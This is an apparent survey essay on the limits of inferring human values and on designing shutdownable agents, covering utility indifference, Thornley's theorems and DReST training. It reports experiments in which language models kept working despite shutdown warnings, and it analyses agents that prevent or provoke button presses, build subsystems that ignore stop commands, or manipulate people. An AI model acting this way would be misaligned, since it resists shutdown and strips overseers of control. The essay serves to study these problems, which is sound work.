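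Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observed behaviour can by itself determine an agent's reward function. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proved a lower bound on how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree about many values. That amount of communication may or may not be practical.

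### One choice between two foods

Suppose Maria always takes the apple when offered an apple or a slice of cake. Most people would conclude she prefers apples, but this assumes that she is good at getting what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann split the explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner *p* is whatever turns those values into behaviour, including all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. Its output is a policy π, a complete list of what the person does in each situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if *p*(*R*) = π. At least three pairs fit Maria:

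| Planner | Value of the apple | Value of the cake | What she takes | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks whatever has the higher value | 1 | 0 | Apple | Apple |
| Picks whatever has the lower value | −1 | 0 | Apple | Cake |
| Takes apples out of habit, whatever the values | 0 | 0 | Apple | Either |

Watching Maria choose a thousand more times would not show which pair is right, because all three predict an apple every time. Changing the menu would not help either, because each pair can be extended to fit her new choice. If she takes a pear and leaves a biscuit, the perfectly anti-rational Maria must value the pear less than the biscuit, and the Maria with no wants must have a habit of taking the pear.

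Every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so there is nothing left to observe. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further assumption.

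A helper that doesn't know which pair is right can do a lot of harm. Values run from −1 to 1, so serving Maria the wrong food could leave her as much as 2 worse off. If the helper flips a coin, its expected loss could still be 1. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general theorem that, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

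Two of Maria's three explanations sound absurd. Scientists often avoid absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. That preference makes many results of this type disappear, but not this one.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function. Suppose the shortest program that describes everything Maria does is a million bits long. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit her can run one on the other and recover her behaviour, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than a million bits. The three absurd or trivial pairs are barely longer:

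- For the habitual Maria, take the million-bit program as the planner and set all values to zero.
- For the rational Maria, give a value of 1 to whatever the program does and 0 to everything else, then pick the highest value.
- For the anti-rational Maria, do the same with two minus signs.

The rational pair is not useful either, although it happens to give the right answer about apples. It treats everything Maria does, including her mistakes, as exactly what she wants.

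A believable explanation has to separate her wants from her mistakes, which takes more information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation of Maria would have to record how strongly such things affect her for each kind of good. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes any believable explanation noticeably longer than the trivial ones, but only as a conjecture, because nobody has an exact definition of "believable". If the difference is 100 bits, a rule that halves the probability for each extra bit makes the habitual Maria about 10³⁰ times as likely as the believable one.

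Part of the result holds without the conjecture. If we reverse both the planner and the values in the most believable explanation of Maria, it predicts the same behaviour and the program grows by only two minus signs. We therefore cannot use simplicity to tell whether she wants something or its exact opposite.

Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the trivial explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out the three pairs above, but not a mixture in which Maria acts from habit in some situations and rationally in the rest. Someone could invent a programming language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but only if they already knew that explanation.

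### Why better predictions do not help

Christiano reaches a similar view from a more practical direction. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, then asks how to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes every difficulty with data and computation. He considers it wide open, even for a person who makes simple decisions in a toy universe.

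Ordinary progress in AI will probably produce systems that predict people well. But a perfect prediction of what a person will do includes their mistakes, so a system that acts on it can only imitate them. To do better than the person, the system needs to know which of their actions not to copy. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". He doubts that such a model is any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Developers also can't train one in the usual way, by rewarding accurate predictions, because accuracy doesn't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part. He thinks a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, if anyone found one, would most likely be something like reproductive success, which isn't what people want from an assistant.

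He makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of error is good enough. He does not expect such a model to work for designing a city or running a company.

### Assumptions about human error

The theorem allows any planner, so the obvious way around it is to make an assumption about the planner. Most research assumes people are noisily rational, meaning they choose each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If Maria values the apple 1.1 more than the cake, she takes it about three times out of four, because e^1.1 is about 3. This assumption rules out an anti-rational Maria, and the observer can calculate differences in value from how often she chooses each food.

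Many human mistakes, however, are systematic. Suppose that Maria wants to eat less cake but chooses it over an apple nine times out of ten when she is tired. Under the noisy model, her choices imply that a tired Maria values cake about 2.2 more than an apple, and more evenings of data only increase confidence in that estimate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how far a person may depart from each of the standard models before conclusions about their reward function become faulty. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very small errors in the assumed model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Mistakes about which options a person had can also be catastrophic, according to earlier work reviewed in *Partial Identifiability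 and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). If the cake had sold out, Maria's taking the apple would not show whether she preferred it to cake.

More realistic models of people can help. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, treats people as planners who look ahead a little, act and then plan again. Their program can recognise a person's goal even when the person fails to reach it. It can do this because the researchers specified one kind of limitation in advance, but people have many others.

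Observation cannot always reveal which bias a person has. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider someone who chooses repeatedly between options and learns from the results. Suppose one restaurant serves a good meal 80% of the time and another 40%, but Tom perceives only three quarters of the good meals as good. To him, the restaurants seem good 60% and 30% of the time. He will behave exactly like an unbiased person in a town where those are the true figures, provided both start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule. An observer who sees only where Tom eats cannot tell whether he is biased.

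Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can expose confirmation bias, where people reinterpret bad results to match what they already believe, by intervening. Suppose the observer makes every visit to a person's favourite restaurant go badly for a while. An unbiased person stops going, but someone already convinced the restaurant is good keeps returning. This would not expose Tom, who perceives every bad meal correctly and so stops going, as an unbiased person would. Few people would also want an assistant to deliberately ruin their meals to learn what they value.

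Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premises normative assumptions, because they concern which wants are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope a few will be enough for a program to infer the rest. But data on behaviour may never show that an assumption is wrong.

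A program could also learn from more than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want his money and call because her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter him by losing and call because his confidence suggests that he will win. Her action is the same in both cases but her reasoning differs, so someone who could read her reasoning could tell what she wants. If Alice is human, they would first have to find out which activity in her brain represents "my cards" and which represents "Bob's confidence". That again requires assumptions about what the parts of a mind mean.

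### Observation in several environments

Even a perfectly understood planner can leave the reward function uncertain. Suppose that Anna studies on three evenings out of four and watches television on the fourth. She may enjoy studying, or she may only want to pass an exam. Under the noisy model, studying must be worth about 1.1 more to her in total, so

*r* + γ*v* = 1.1.

Here *r* is how much more she enjoys an evening of studying than one of television, *v* is how much she values passing, and the discount factor γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. If γ = 0.9, her behavior fits *r* = 1.1 and *v* = 0, but it also fits *r* = 0 and *v* = 1.22.

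Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed how large this ambiguity is. In an environment with *n* situations, an observer who knows the policy perfectly can still choose any *n* numbers for how good it is to be in each situation, and some reward function will fit. They also showed that, in general, observing behaviour under two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward function, except for a constant added to every reward, which has no effect on behaviour. Suppose Ben has the same tastes as Anna but less patience, with γ = 0.5. If both enjoy studying, he also studies on 75% of evenings. If both only want to pass, he studies on about 65%. Watching them both therefore reveals *r* and *v*. A different environment for Anna might be a course with no exam.

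In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer choose environments one after another and see optimal behaviour in each. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions under which two people's behaviour is enough to identify what they value. The choice of environments matters more than the amount of data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that observing a person in one fixed environment leaves their values completely undetermined in situations they never reach. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) finds that even unlimited feedback in one environment may not determine a reward function that works in others.

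These results need strong assumptions. Anna and Ben must have the same tastes, both must be noisily rational, and the observer must know how patient each of them is. If the assumed discount factors are wrong, the true reward function may not be among those that fit, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows. Varying the environment also does nothing to solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because an anti-rational Anna with reversed values would behave like the rational one in every course and at every level of patience.

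People may also still be finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a program that watches such a learner, for instance someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If we assume only that the learner's average loss shrinks to zero over time, the program can identify the best option by copying the learner's latest choice. But it cannot work out how much the learner values the other options, because a person who ends up watching only thrillers may rank comedies second or last. Under the stronger assumption that the learner becomes noisily rational, with increasingly accurate estimates of the rewards, the program can recover those values too. A film service needs them only if it has to recommend something when no thriller is available.

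### Asking people

AI companies mostly learn what people value by asking them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Someone who wants to know what Maria likes could also ask her.

The theorem also applies to asking people what they want, because their answers are behaviour too. The anti-rational Maria would name the food she wants less. Asking helps only if the observer assumes that people mostly mean what they say, which is a much weaker assumption than a full model of their errors. That assumption would be enough for an assistant to fetch someone the right lunch.

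Asking people what they value is less satisfactory when they don't have a settled answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which question order changed how people assessed their own values. In another study, people disagreed about which of two choices was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of them. A system that learns from answers therefore needs a way to choose between a person's conflicting answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises methods that give less weight to every answer to a question that tends to trigger a bias, because they also discount answers from people who avoided the bias. The alternative is to judge each answer separately, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a biased answer.

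A learning system may also change the people it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention advertising systems that show people manipulative adverts and infer from the resulting sales that people like the product. They prove that overriding an imperfectly rational person can increase a system's expected reward, even if its reward function is correct, because the person would pursue that reward more effectively under the system's control.

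Alignment doesn't require a complete reward function, because an assistant that is trying to do what someone intends can ask questions and accept correction when it makes a mistake. As Christiano expects, the remaining gap is largest in decisions so complex that the person can't judge the result.

### Nayebi's model of agreement

Nayebi, whose paper appeared at the AI conference AAAI, studies what it costs to agree on values when everyone communicates honestly. He models alignment as agreement between *N* agents, some of them people and some AI systems, about *M* objectives. Each objective *f* gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents know different things about which state is the true one, and they may begin with different beliefs about how likely each state is. They exchange messages until, for every objective and every pair of agents *i* and *k*,

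Pr(|E*ᵢ*[*f*] − E*ₖ*[*f*]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

E*ᵢ*[*f*] is the score agent *i* expects, given what it knows by then. For any two agents, the probability that their expectations differ by more than a tolerance ε must be below δ.

An earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), explains the messages with two agents, Alice and a robot called Rob. Suppose a loan scores 1 if the borrower has both a job and savings, and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally likely. Alice knows only that the borrower has a job, and Rob knows only that the borrower has savings. Alice expects a score of 1/2 and tells Rob. She would have said 0 if the borrower had no job, so Rob now knows the borrower has one and expects a score of 1. When he tells Alice, she can work out that the borrower has savings, and they agree.

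Scott Aaronson had already proved that when two agents start from the same beliefs, as these do, the number of messages grows only in proportion to 1/(δε²), regardless of the number of states. Nayebi drops that assumption because people and AI systems will often start from different beliefs.

His most general result is a lower bound. For some objectives and some initial beliefs, every method of reaching agreement needs at least

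Ω(*M* × *N*² × log(1/ε)) bits.

The symbol Ω means "at least this much, up to a constant factor", and the paper doesn't give the constant. The bound is proportional to *M*, the number of objectives, and to *N*². The number of pairs who have to agree also grows roughly as *N*². The term log(1/ε) grows slowly as the tolerance ε shrinks. The probability of failure δ does not appear, so the bound is the same however certain the agents want to be.

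With 1,000 objectives, ten agents and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives 1,000 × 100 × 6.64, where 6.64 is the approximate base-2 logarithm of 100. The result is about 664,000 bits, or about 83 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. With ten objectives, it is under one kilobyte.

The number of agents can matter more. If eight billion people had to agree on just ten objectives, the formula would give about 4 × 10²¹ bits, or 66 gigabytes per person.

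Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. The bound supports this only if the number of values that need separate agreement is enormous. For example, if each combination of 100 yes-or-no facts needed its own objective, there would be about 10³⁰ objectives. The theorem doesn't show that human values require so many separate agreements. Someone who dislikes lies may dislike them for the same reason in a million situations, and could convey that with far fewer than a million agreements.

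### How the agents can reach agreement

Nayebi also gives algorithms, so agreement is possible in his model. They deal with one objective at a time, in two stages. The agents pass their current expectations along a network that connects them all, and each message rules out some states, until they can construct a set of starting beliefs that they could all have shared. They adopt those beliefs and then use Aaronson's method. If there are *D* possible states, the number of messages is at most proportional to

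*M* × *N*² × *D* + *M*³ × *N*⁷/(ε² × δ²).

The messages can be as crude as "high", "medium" or "low" without changing this formula.

If 20 yes-or-no facts describe the state, *D* is about a million. With δ = 0.01 and the 1,000 objectives and ten agents above, the first part of the formula comes to about 10¹¹ messages and the second to about 10²⁴. The guarantee is therefore far larger than the general lower bound of 664,000 bits, and the communication actually needed could be anywhere in between.

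The lower bound is higher for a narrower class of methods, those that first construct shared beliefs in a particular way and let no single bit of a message change anyone's beliefs very much. If the agents' initial beliefs are 0.5 apart on Nayebi's scale, which runs from 0 to 1 in this result, the bound for the same example rises to about 52 billion bits. That is close to the first part of the formula for the algorithm. Nayebi correctly describes the two bounds as matching up to a polynomial term, but the 10²⁴ comes from that term.

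The agents so far have unlimited computing power. Nayebi also analyses limited agents, who estimate each other's beliefs by sampling and whose conversation must closely resemble one between ideal reasoners. Even for two agents with shared beliefs, one objective and very loose tolerances, his upper limit on the number of steps is a number with about 19 trillion digits. This limit is for one method, and it doesn't show that agreement must take that long. He also proves that sampling methods of this type need exponentially many samples in the worst case, but other methods might avoid this, so the proof resembles a barrier result.

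In the worst case, a state is so rare that samples almost never contain it. If a dangerous situation arises once in a million conversations, 10,000 random tests will miss it 99% of the time. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how people score it, is "globally inevitable". His argument better supports the advice he draws from it, to focus tests on the situations where failure would do the most harm instead of spreading them evenly.

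### Whether a few values are enough

Nayebi mainly recommends agreeing on a small number of values, and in later work he proposes a short, ordered list of them for systems that accept correction. Limiting the number of values changes which cases a solution must handle. Under the formula, reducing 1,000 objectives to ten divides the lower bound by 100 and the larger part of the resources the algorithm needs by a million.

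Someone who mainly fears a catastrophe might accept this, because people can still fix other mistakes if the system stays honest and lets them correct it. It would not satisfy someone who hoped that AI would act on everything people care about, since it omits every value that is not on the list. The model also doesn't specify who should choose the list. Reducing the number of agents is even more effective, since the overhead depends on *N*², but it means leaving people out.

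Current training already has few objectives. Nayebi relates his model to RLHF by treating helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy as five objectives, raters and AI systems as the agents, and ratings as the messages. With 50 raters, one AI system and a tolerance of 0.01, the lower bound on communication is about 86,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes, which is too low to be an obstacle to training.

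The comparison also leaves out how RLHF handles disagreement. Raters don't usually talk to each other or to the model until every pair agrees. Developers combine their ratings and train the model on the result, even if the raters still disagree. Nayebi defends his model as a best case, with perfectly rational agents and no deception, and argues that anything hard there will be harder in practice. But RLHF is not simply a harder version of his problem, because it doesn't require everyone to agree. The trained model may therefore satisfy the average rater without satisfying any actual person.

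Agreement also differs from alignment. Two agents can agree on a score and both be wrong, or an AI system can report the expected score and then pursue something else. An assistant can also try to do what someone intends while still disagreeing with that person about many other things.

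## Building an agent that lets itself be shut down

People can correct an AI system's values only while the system lets them, and the crudest correction is to switch it off. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that

- shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button;
- does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
- otherwise pursues its goals competently.

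Without the third condition, a machine that does nothing would qualify. The second condition covers causing the button press as well as preventing it, because an agent that wants to shut down might misbehave until someone presses the button.

An agent that always did what people wanted would also shut down whenever they wanted, so solving alignment would solve the shutdown problem too. Thornley treats shutdown separately because alignment may fail, and people would then need the shutdown button most.

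Some language models have already ignored shutdown in experiments. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 still answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to shut down. Thorstad takes these results as a reason to give clear instructions, and as only weak evidence that models would resist a clear and well-explained request. The theoretical work concerns agents for which clear instructions might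 not be enough.

### Why a utility maximizer tampers with the button

Suppose an agent writes reports, values each at 1 and expects to write ten more if nobody presses the button. Its designers also give it a payoff for shutting down when someone does. If the agent leaves the button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone will press it. By giving up one report, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected payoffs are:

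| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent pressing | Cause pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

The agent leaves the button alone only if the payoff for shutting down is between 7.75 and 10.25. If tampering loses the agent a tenth of a report instead of a whole one, the range shrinks to between about 9.78 and 10.03. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved the general result that the agent will give something up to prevent the button from being pressed if the payoff is too low, and to cause it to be pressed if the payoff is too high.

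Designers can't simply choose the right shutdown payoff in advance, because the agent's prospects change. If it discovers a way to write 30 reports instead of 10, a payoff of 10 is too low.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people, and asked what would happen if the AI did not care whether the person used it. Soares and colleagues examined a version of this idea in which the payoff adjusts itself. Let *U*ₙ be the utility function for normal work and *U*ₛ one that rewards shutting down properly. If someone presses the button, the agent receives

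*U*ₛ + E[*U*ₙ | not pressed] − E[*U*ₛ | pressed],

where E stands for the expected value, given what the agent did beforehand. The last two terms compensate the agent for the work it misses and cancel whatever it expected to gain or lose by shutting down. On average, it therefore gets the same whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button and won't give up any normal work merely to change the chance of that.

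They also found two ways it fails. Suppose the agent is writing software to control cranes on a building site, and making the cranes obey a stop command would take an extra minute. *U*ₛ may penalise runaway cranes severely, but the compensation cancels the penalty, so the agent leaves the command out to save time. It has no reason to make anything it builds obey the button. *Human Control* (2023) rules this out by defining a system as shut down only when its subagents have shut down too.

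The second failure is that the agent can gain by having its button pressed whenever it is unlucky. Suppose normal work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of normal work, given that the button isn't pressed, is 10. The agent receives the same amount as compensation when the arm presses the button, so it expects 10 either way and builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it is unlucky, so that people press the button for it.

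These failures don't prove that the shutdown problem is unsolvable. Soares and colleagues thought it possible that no simple combination of the two utility functions would work, and they listed five requirements that a solution should meet. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) later described agents that provably meet all five. It also described a case in which such an agent is less corrigible (open to correction) than people would like, so the five requirements don't fully express the informal goal.

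### Thornley's three theorems

Soares and colleagues considered only agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley's theorems apply more widely, to agents whose preferences meet a list of conditions. A "lottery" here is a set of possible futures with the probability the agent assigns to each.

| Premise | In plain words | Used in theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | Adding or removing other options does not change which of two lotteries the agent prefers | 1, 2, 3 |
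| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward induction | The agent predicts what it would do next and judges its present options accordingly | 1 |
| Indifference to attempted manipulation | The agent does not mind tampering in itself, only what follows from it | 1 |
| Indifference to shifts between equals | Moving probability between two equally good lotteries makes no difference | 1 |
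| Better chances | If A is better than B, a higher chance of A instead of B is better too | 1 |
| **Completeness** | **Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them exactly equally good** | **2, 3** |
| Pareto indifference | Only the achievement at each step and the time of shutdown matter | 3 |
| Minimal patience | The agent sometimes accepts less now for more later | 3 |

The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make pressing less likely or make it more likely, without giving anything up. The agent will reliably try to prevent pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to cause pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen afterwards. The proof relies mainly on "better chances", because tampering makes the preferred outcome more probable.

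An agent with no preference either way would escape this result. The second theorem shows why a useful agent will rarely be in that position if its preferences are complete. Suppose an agent looks for facts and can find from zero to five before it is shut down, either early or late. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer whenever the shutdown time is the same. If it has no preference between four facts with an early shutdown and three with a late one, completeness means it must find them equally good. Five facts with an early shutdown are better than four, so they must also be better than three with a late shutdown. Each late outcome can therefore tie with at most one early outcome. Of the 36 possible early-late pairs, at most six can be ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30.

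The third theorem drops the assumption that tampering requires no sacrifice. Suppose the agent prefers finding five facts today and four tomorrow to finding six today and two tomorrow, and prefers six and two to six followed by shutdown. By transitivity, it prefers five and four to six followed by shutdown, so it will give up a fact today to avoid being shut down tomorrow. If the second preference is reversed, a similar argument shows that the agent will sometimes give something up to cause shutdown. More patient agents will sacrifice more, but patience also helps make an agent useful.

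To be sure that an agent will leave its button alone, designers must therefore make it violate at least one premise. Thornley considers each in turn. An agent without backward induction could not think even one step ahead, and one without better chances could hardly act sensibly under uncertainty. Utility indifference violates option set independence but has the problems described above.

Designers could also train an agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts anyone could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough, because engineers can't reliably predict how trained systems will behave and "tampering" is a complicated concept.

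Thorstad thinks this premise deserves more attention. A request to stop is evidence that continuing would do harm, and an agent that cares about what people want would not be indifferent between obeying and ignoring it. He compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting off the street but drops it when told to. Thornley's theorems leave out such requests, so Thorstad argues that they don't show that AI would resist a warning of catastrophe.

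This depends on the agent caring about the right thing. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that maximises people's internal satisfaction but is uncertain what produces it. Such an agent would learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley proposes dropping completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can have a "preferential gap" between two options, meaning it neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good.

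A small bonus shows the difference between a gap and indifference. Someone indifferent between two £10 notes will take whichever comes with an extra penny, but someone who can't decide whether to become a nurse or a teacher will usually remain undecided if the teaching job pays £1 a year more.

Suppose an agent has to summarise a legal case and may shut down at noon or at six. By noon it can produce a summary that scores 3 or 1, and by six one that scores 6 or 4. It prefers the higher score at each time. If its preferences were complete and it had no preference between 3 at noon and 4 at six, it would have to prefer 6 at six to 3 at noon, which would give it a reason to delay its shutdown. If there is instead a gap between every noon summary and every six o'clock summary, it has no such reason.

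The proposal is called POST, short for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. The agent's preferences between trajectories of the same length make it useful, but it has no preferences between trajectories of different lengths. In the example with the facts, all 36 pairs can then be gaps.

Real agents rarely know exactly when they will shut down. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) reports that Thornley has proved that POST and some further conditions make an agent behave as if it were certain that it could not affect when it shuts down. The paper's October 2026 online update tests a simpler property called neutrality. A neutral agent chooses one option over another if it is at least as good for every possible shutdown time and better for at least one, regardless of how that choice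 changes the probabilities of those times.

In one test question, a model has a 65% chance of shutting down early, with a summary that scores 3, and a 35% chance of shutting down late, with a summary that scores 9. It can spend some time writing a script that changes these chances to 25% and 75%, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an ordinary maximizer would write it. A neutral agent would not, because the script lowers the score whether the model shuts down early or late.

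Neutrality only stops the agent from sacrificing performance to influence shutdown, which is weaker than a promise never to touch the button. If an action improves the agent's work at every shutdown time and also delays shutdown, a neutral agent will take it. The definition also doesn't cover actions that make one of the shutdown times impossible, though an agent would rarely be certain that an action does this. Thornley doesn't require the agent to repair a broken button or to build only successors that shut down, both of which Soares and colleagues wanted.

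### The money-pump objection

The usual objection to incomplete preferences is that someone could exploit an agent that has them. Suppose the agent plans to deliver the 3-point summary at noon. Someone offers to change the plan to the 4-point summary at six, and the agent, having no preference, accepts. The same person then offers the 1-point summary at noon, and it accepts again. It now has a plan it considers worse than its original one. An agent that accepts each such offer with probability one half will end up with the worse plan a quarter of the time. Repeating these trades for a small fee each time creates a money pump. If training penalises such losses, it might also push the agent towards complete preferences, and the theorems would then apply again.

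The reply is that a gap in the agent's preferences allows it to accept a trade but never requires it to. The agent can follow a rule never to choose an option worse than one it has already given up. It would then accept the first offer and refuse the second. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) cites several papers on incomplete preferences in such sequences of choices.

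The rule has a drawback. Once the agent has given up the 3-point summary, it will reliably keep the later shutdown rather than accept the 1-point summary at noon, whereas POST alone would leave that choice open. The rule answers the objection that incomplete preferences must lead to losses, but designers would still have to check that the agent's memory of past offers doesn't give it reasons to avoid shutdown.

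### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley and colleagues first tried the idea in a gridworld, a small grid of squares on which an agent moves and collects coins. A run ends after a fixed number of moves unless the agent steps on a square that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent learns to choose whichever run length offers more coins. An agent that satisfies POST should choose the length of its run at random and then collect as many coins as it can in that time.

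Their reward function, called DReST, makes a length less rewarding the more often the agent has already chosen it. The agent plays the same grid many times without remembering earlier runs. In run number *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here *k* is the number of lengths available, *a* is how many earlier runs had the length the agent has now chosen, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of that length. The later experiments set λ at 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in each of its first four runs. In the fifth run, choosing the long one again multiplies its reward by 0.9² = 0.81, and choosing the short one multiplies it by 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23. The agent doesn't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between the lengths and does best by choosing at random. Dividing by *m* makes a perfect short run count as much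 as a perfect long one. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy maximising this reward chooses all lengths equally often and performs as well as possible at each.

The 2024 experiments trained simple agents, which stored their choices in a table, on a single grid. The agents learned the intended behaviour, but the experiments didn't show whether neural networks could learn it and apply it elsewhere. Cullen and colleagues therefore trained networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, on 976 grids of up to five by five squares, and tested them on 200 grids whose layouts were not in the training set.

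The October 2026 update adds four language models, which the researchers trained on 2,048 written questions. A typical question offers a better or worse analysis with shutdown after 50,000 steps, and a better or worse one with shutdown after 100,000. The 500 test questions cover kinds of tasks that were not in the training set.

Both experiments measure two things. The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The usefulness score is the share of the best possible result that the agent achieves for the length it chose. These are the results of ordinary training and DReST on the test sets:

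| Agent | Neutrality, ordinary | Neutrality, DReST | Usefulness, ordinary | Usefulness, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld agent, PPO | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Gridworld agent, A2C | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.998 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.999 | 0.993 |

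An agent that chose one length about 79% of the time would get a neutrality score of 0.75. The researchers calculated the language models' scores from eight answers to each question. Even perfectly random choices would average only about 0.90 on so few answers, so gpt-oss-20b is close to the maximum. In the gridworlds, the agents trained with DReST did better than the ordinary agents on new grids but worse on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing randomly stopped the DReST agents from memorising particular grids.

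The training questions involve no uncertainty about when shutdown happens. To test whether the models would also refuse to give something up for influence over their shutdown, the researchers gave them 500 questions like the one about the script. The models made this trade 5 to 20 percentage points less often after DReST than after ordinary training. On a further test, in which the trade raised the expected score only slightly, the reduction was 17 to 27 points. The theory predicts this effect, but 5 points is small for something meant to work as a failsafe.

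An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported better results, with neutrality scores of almost exactly 1 for two smaller language models. The researchers later found that the order of the options in the questions had produced part of their language-model results. They reran the experiments with larger models, shuffled the options, and let the models reason before answering. The wording may still affect the results, since the researchers now tell the models to consider what they "actually want" and not only do the arithmetic.

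None of these agents had a real off switch that it could disable. The language models chose from two or four written options, and the researchers have yet to test agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. The experiments also don't show what happens when an agent has learned harmful goals, which is the situation POST is intended for. The researchers acknowledge that training an agent to satisfy POST reliably could be as hard as aligning it. They expect it to be easier because a program can measure the length of a run exactly, and nobody can measure with the same precision whether an outcome is what people want.

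Thorstad objects that satisfying POST reduces an agent's performance. Suppose an agent can collect two coins in a short run or four in a long one. An ordinary agent collects four, while an agent that satisfies POST collects three on average. If the long run offers 100 coins, the POST agent collects only 51 on average, but it still gets a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares each run with the best run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley argues that neutral agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense when they are uncertain when they will shut down, but no experiment has tested this.

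People who mainly fear an agent that resists shutdown may accept this loss. A company whose agent needs another hour to finish a job would find it harder to accept, because a neutral agent would not sacrifice any quality to get the extra time. The proposal may therefore be uncompetitive in work where running longer is worth a lot.

### Nayebi's ordered safety values

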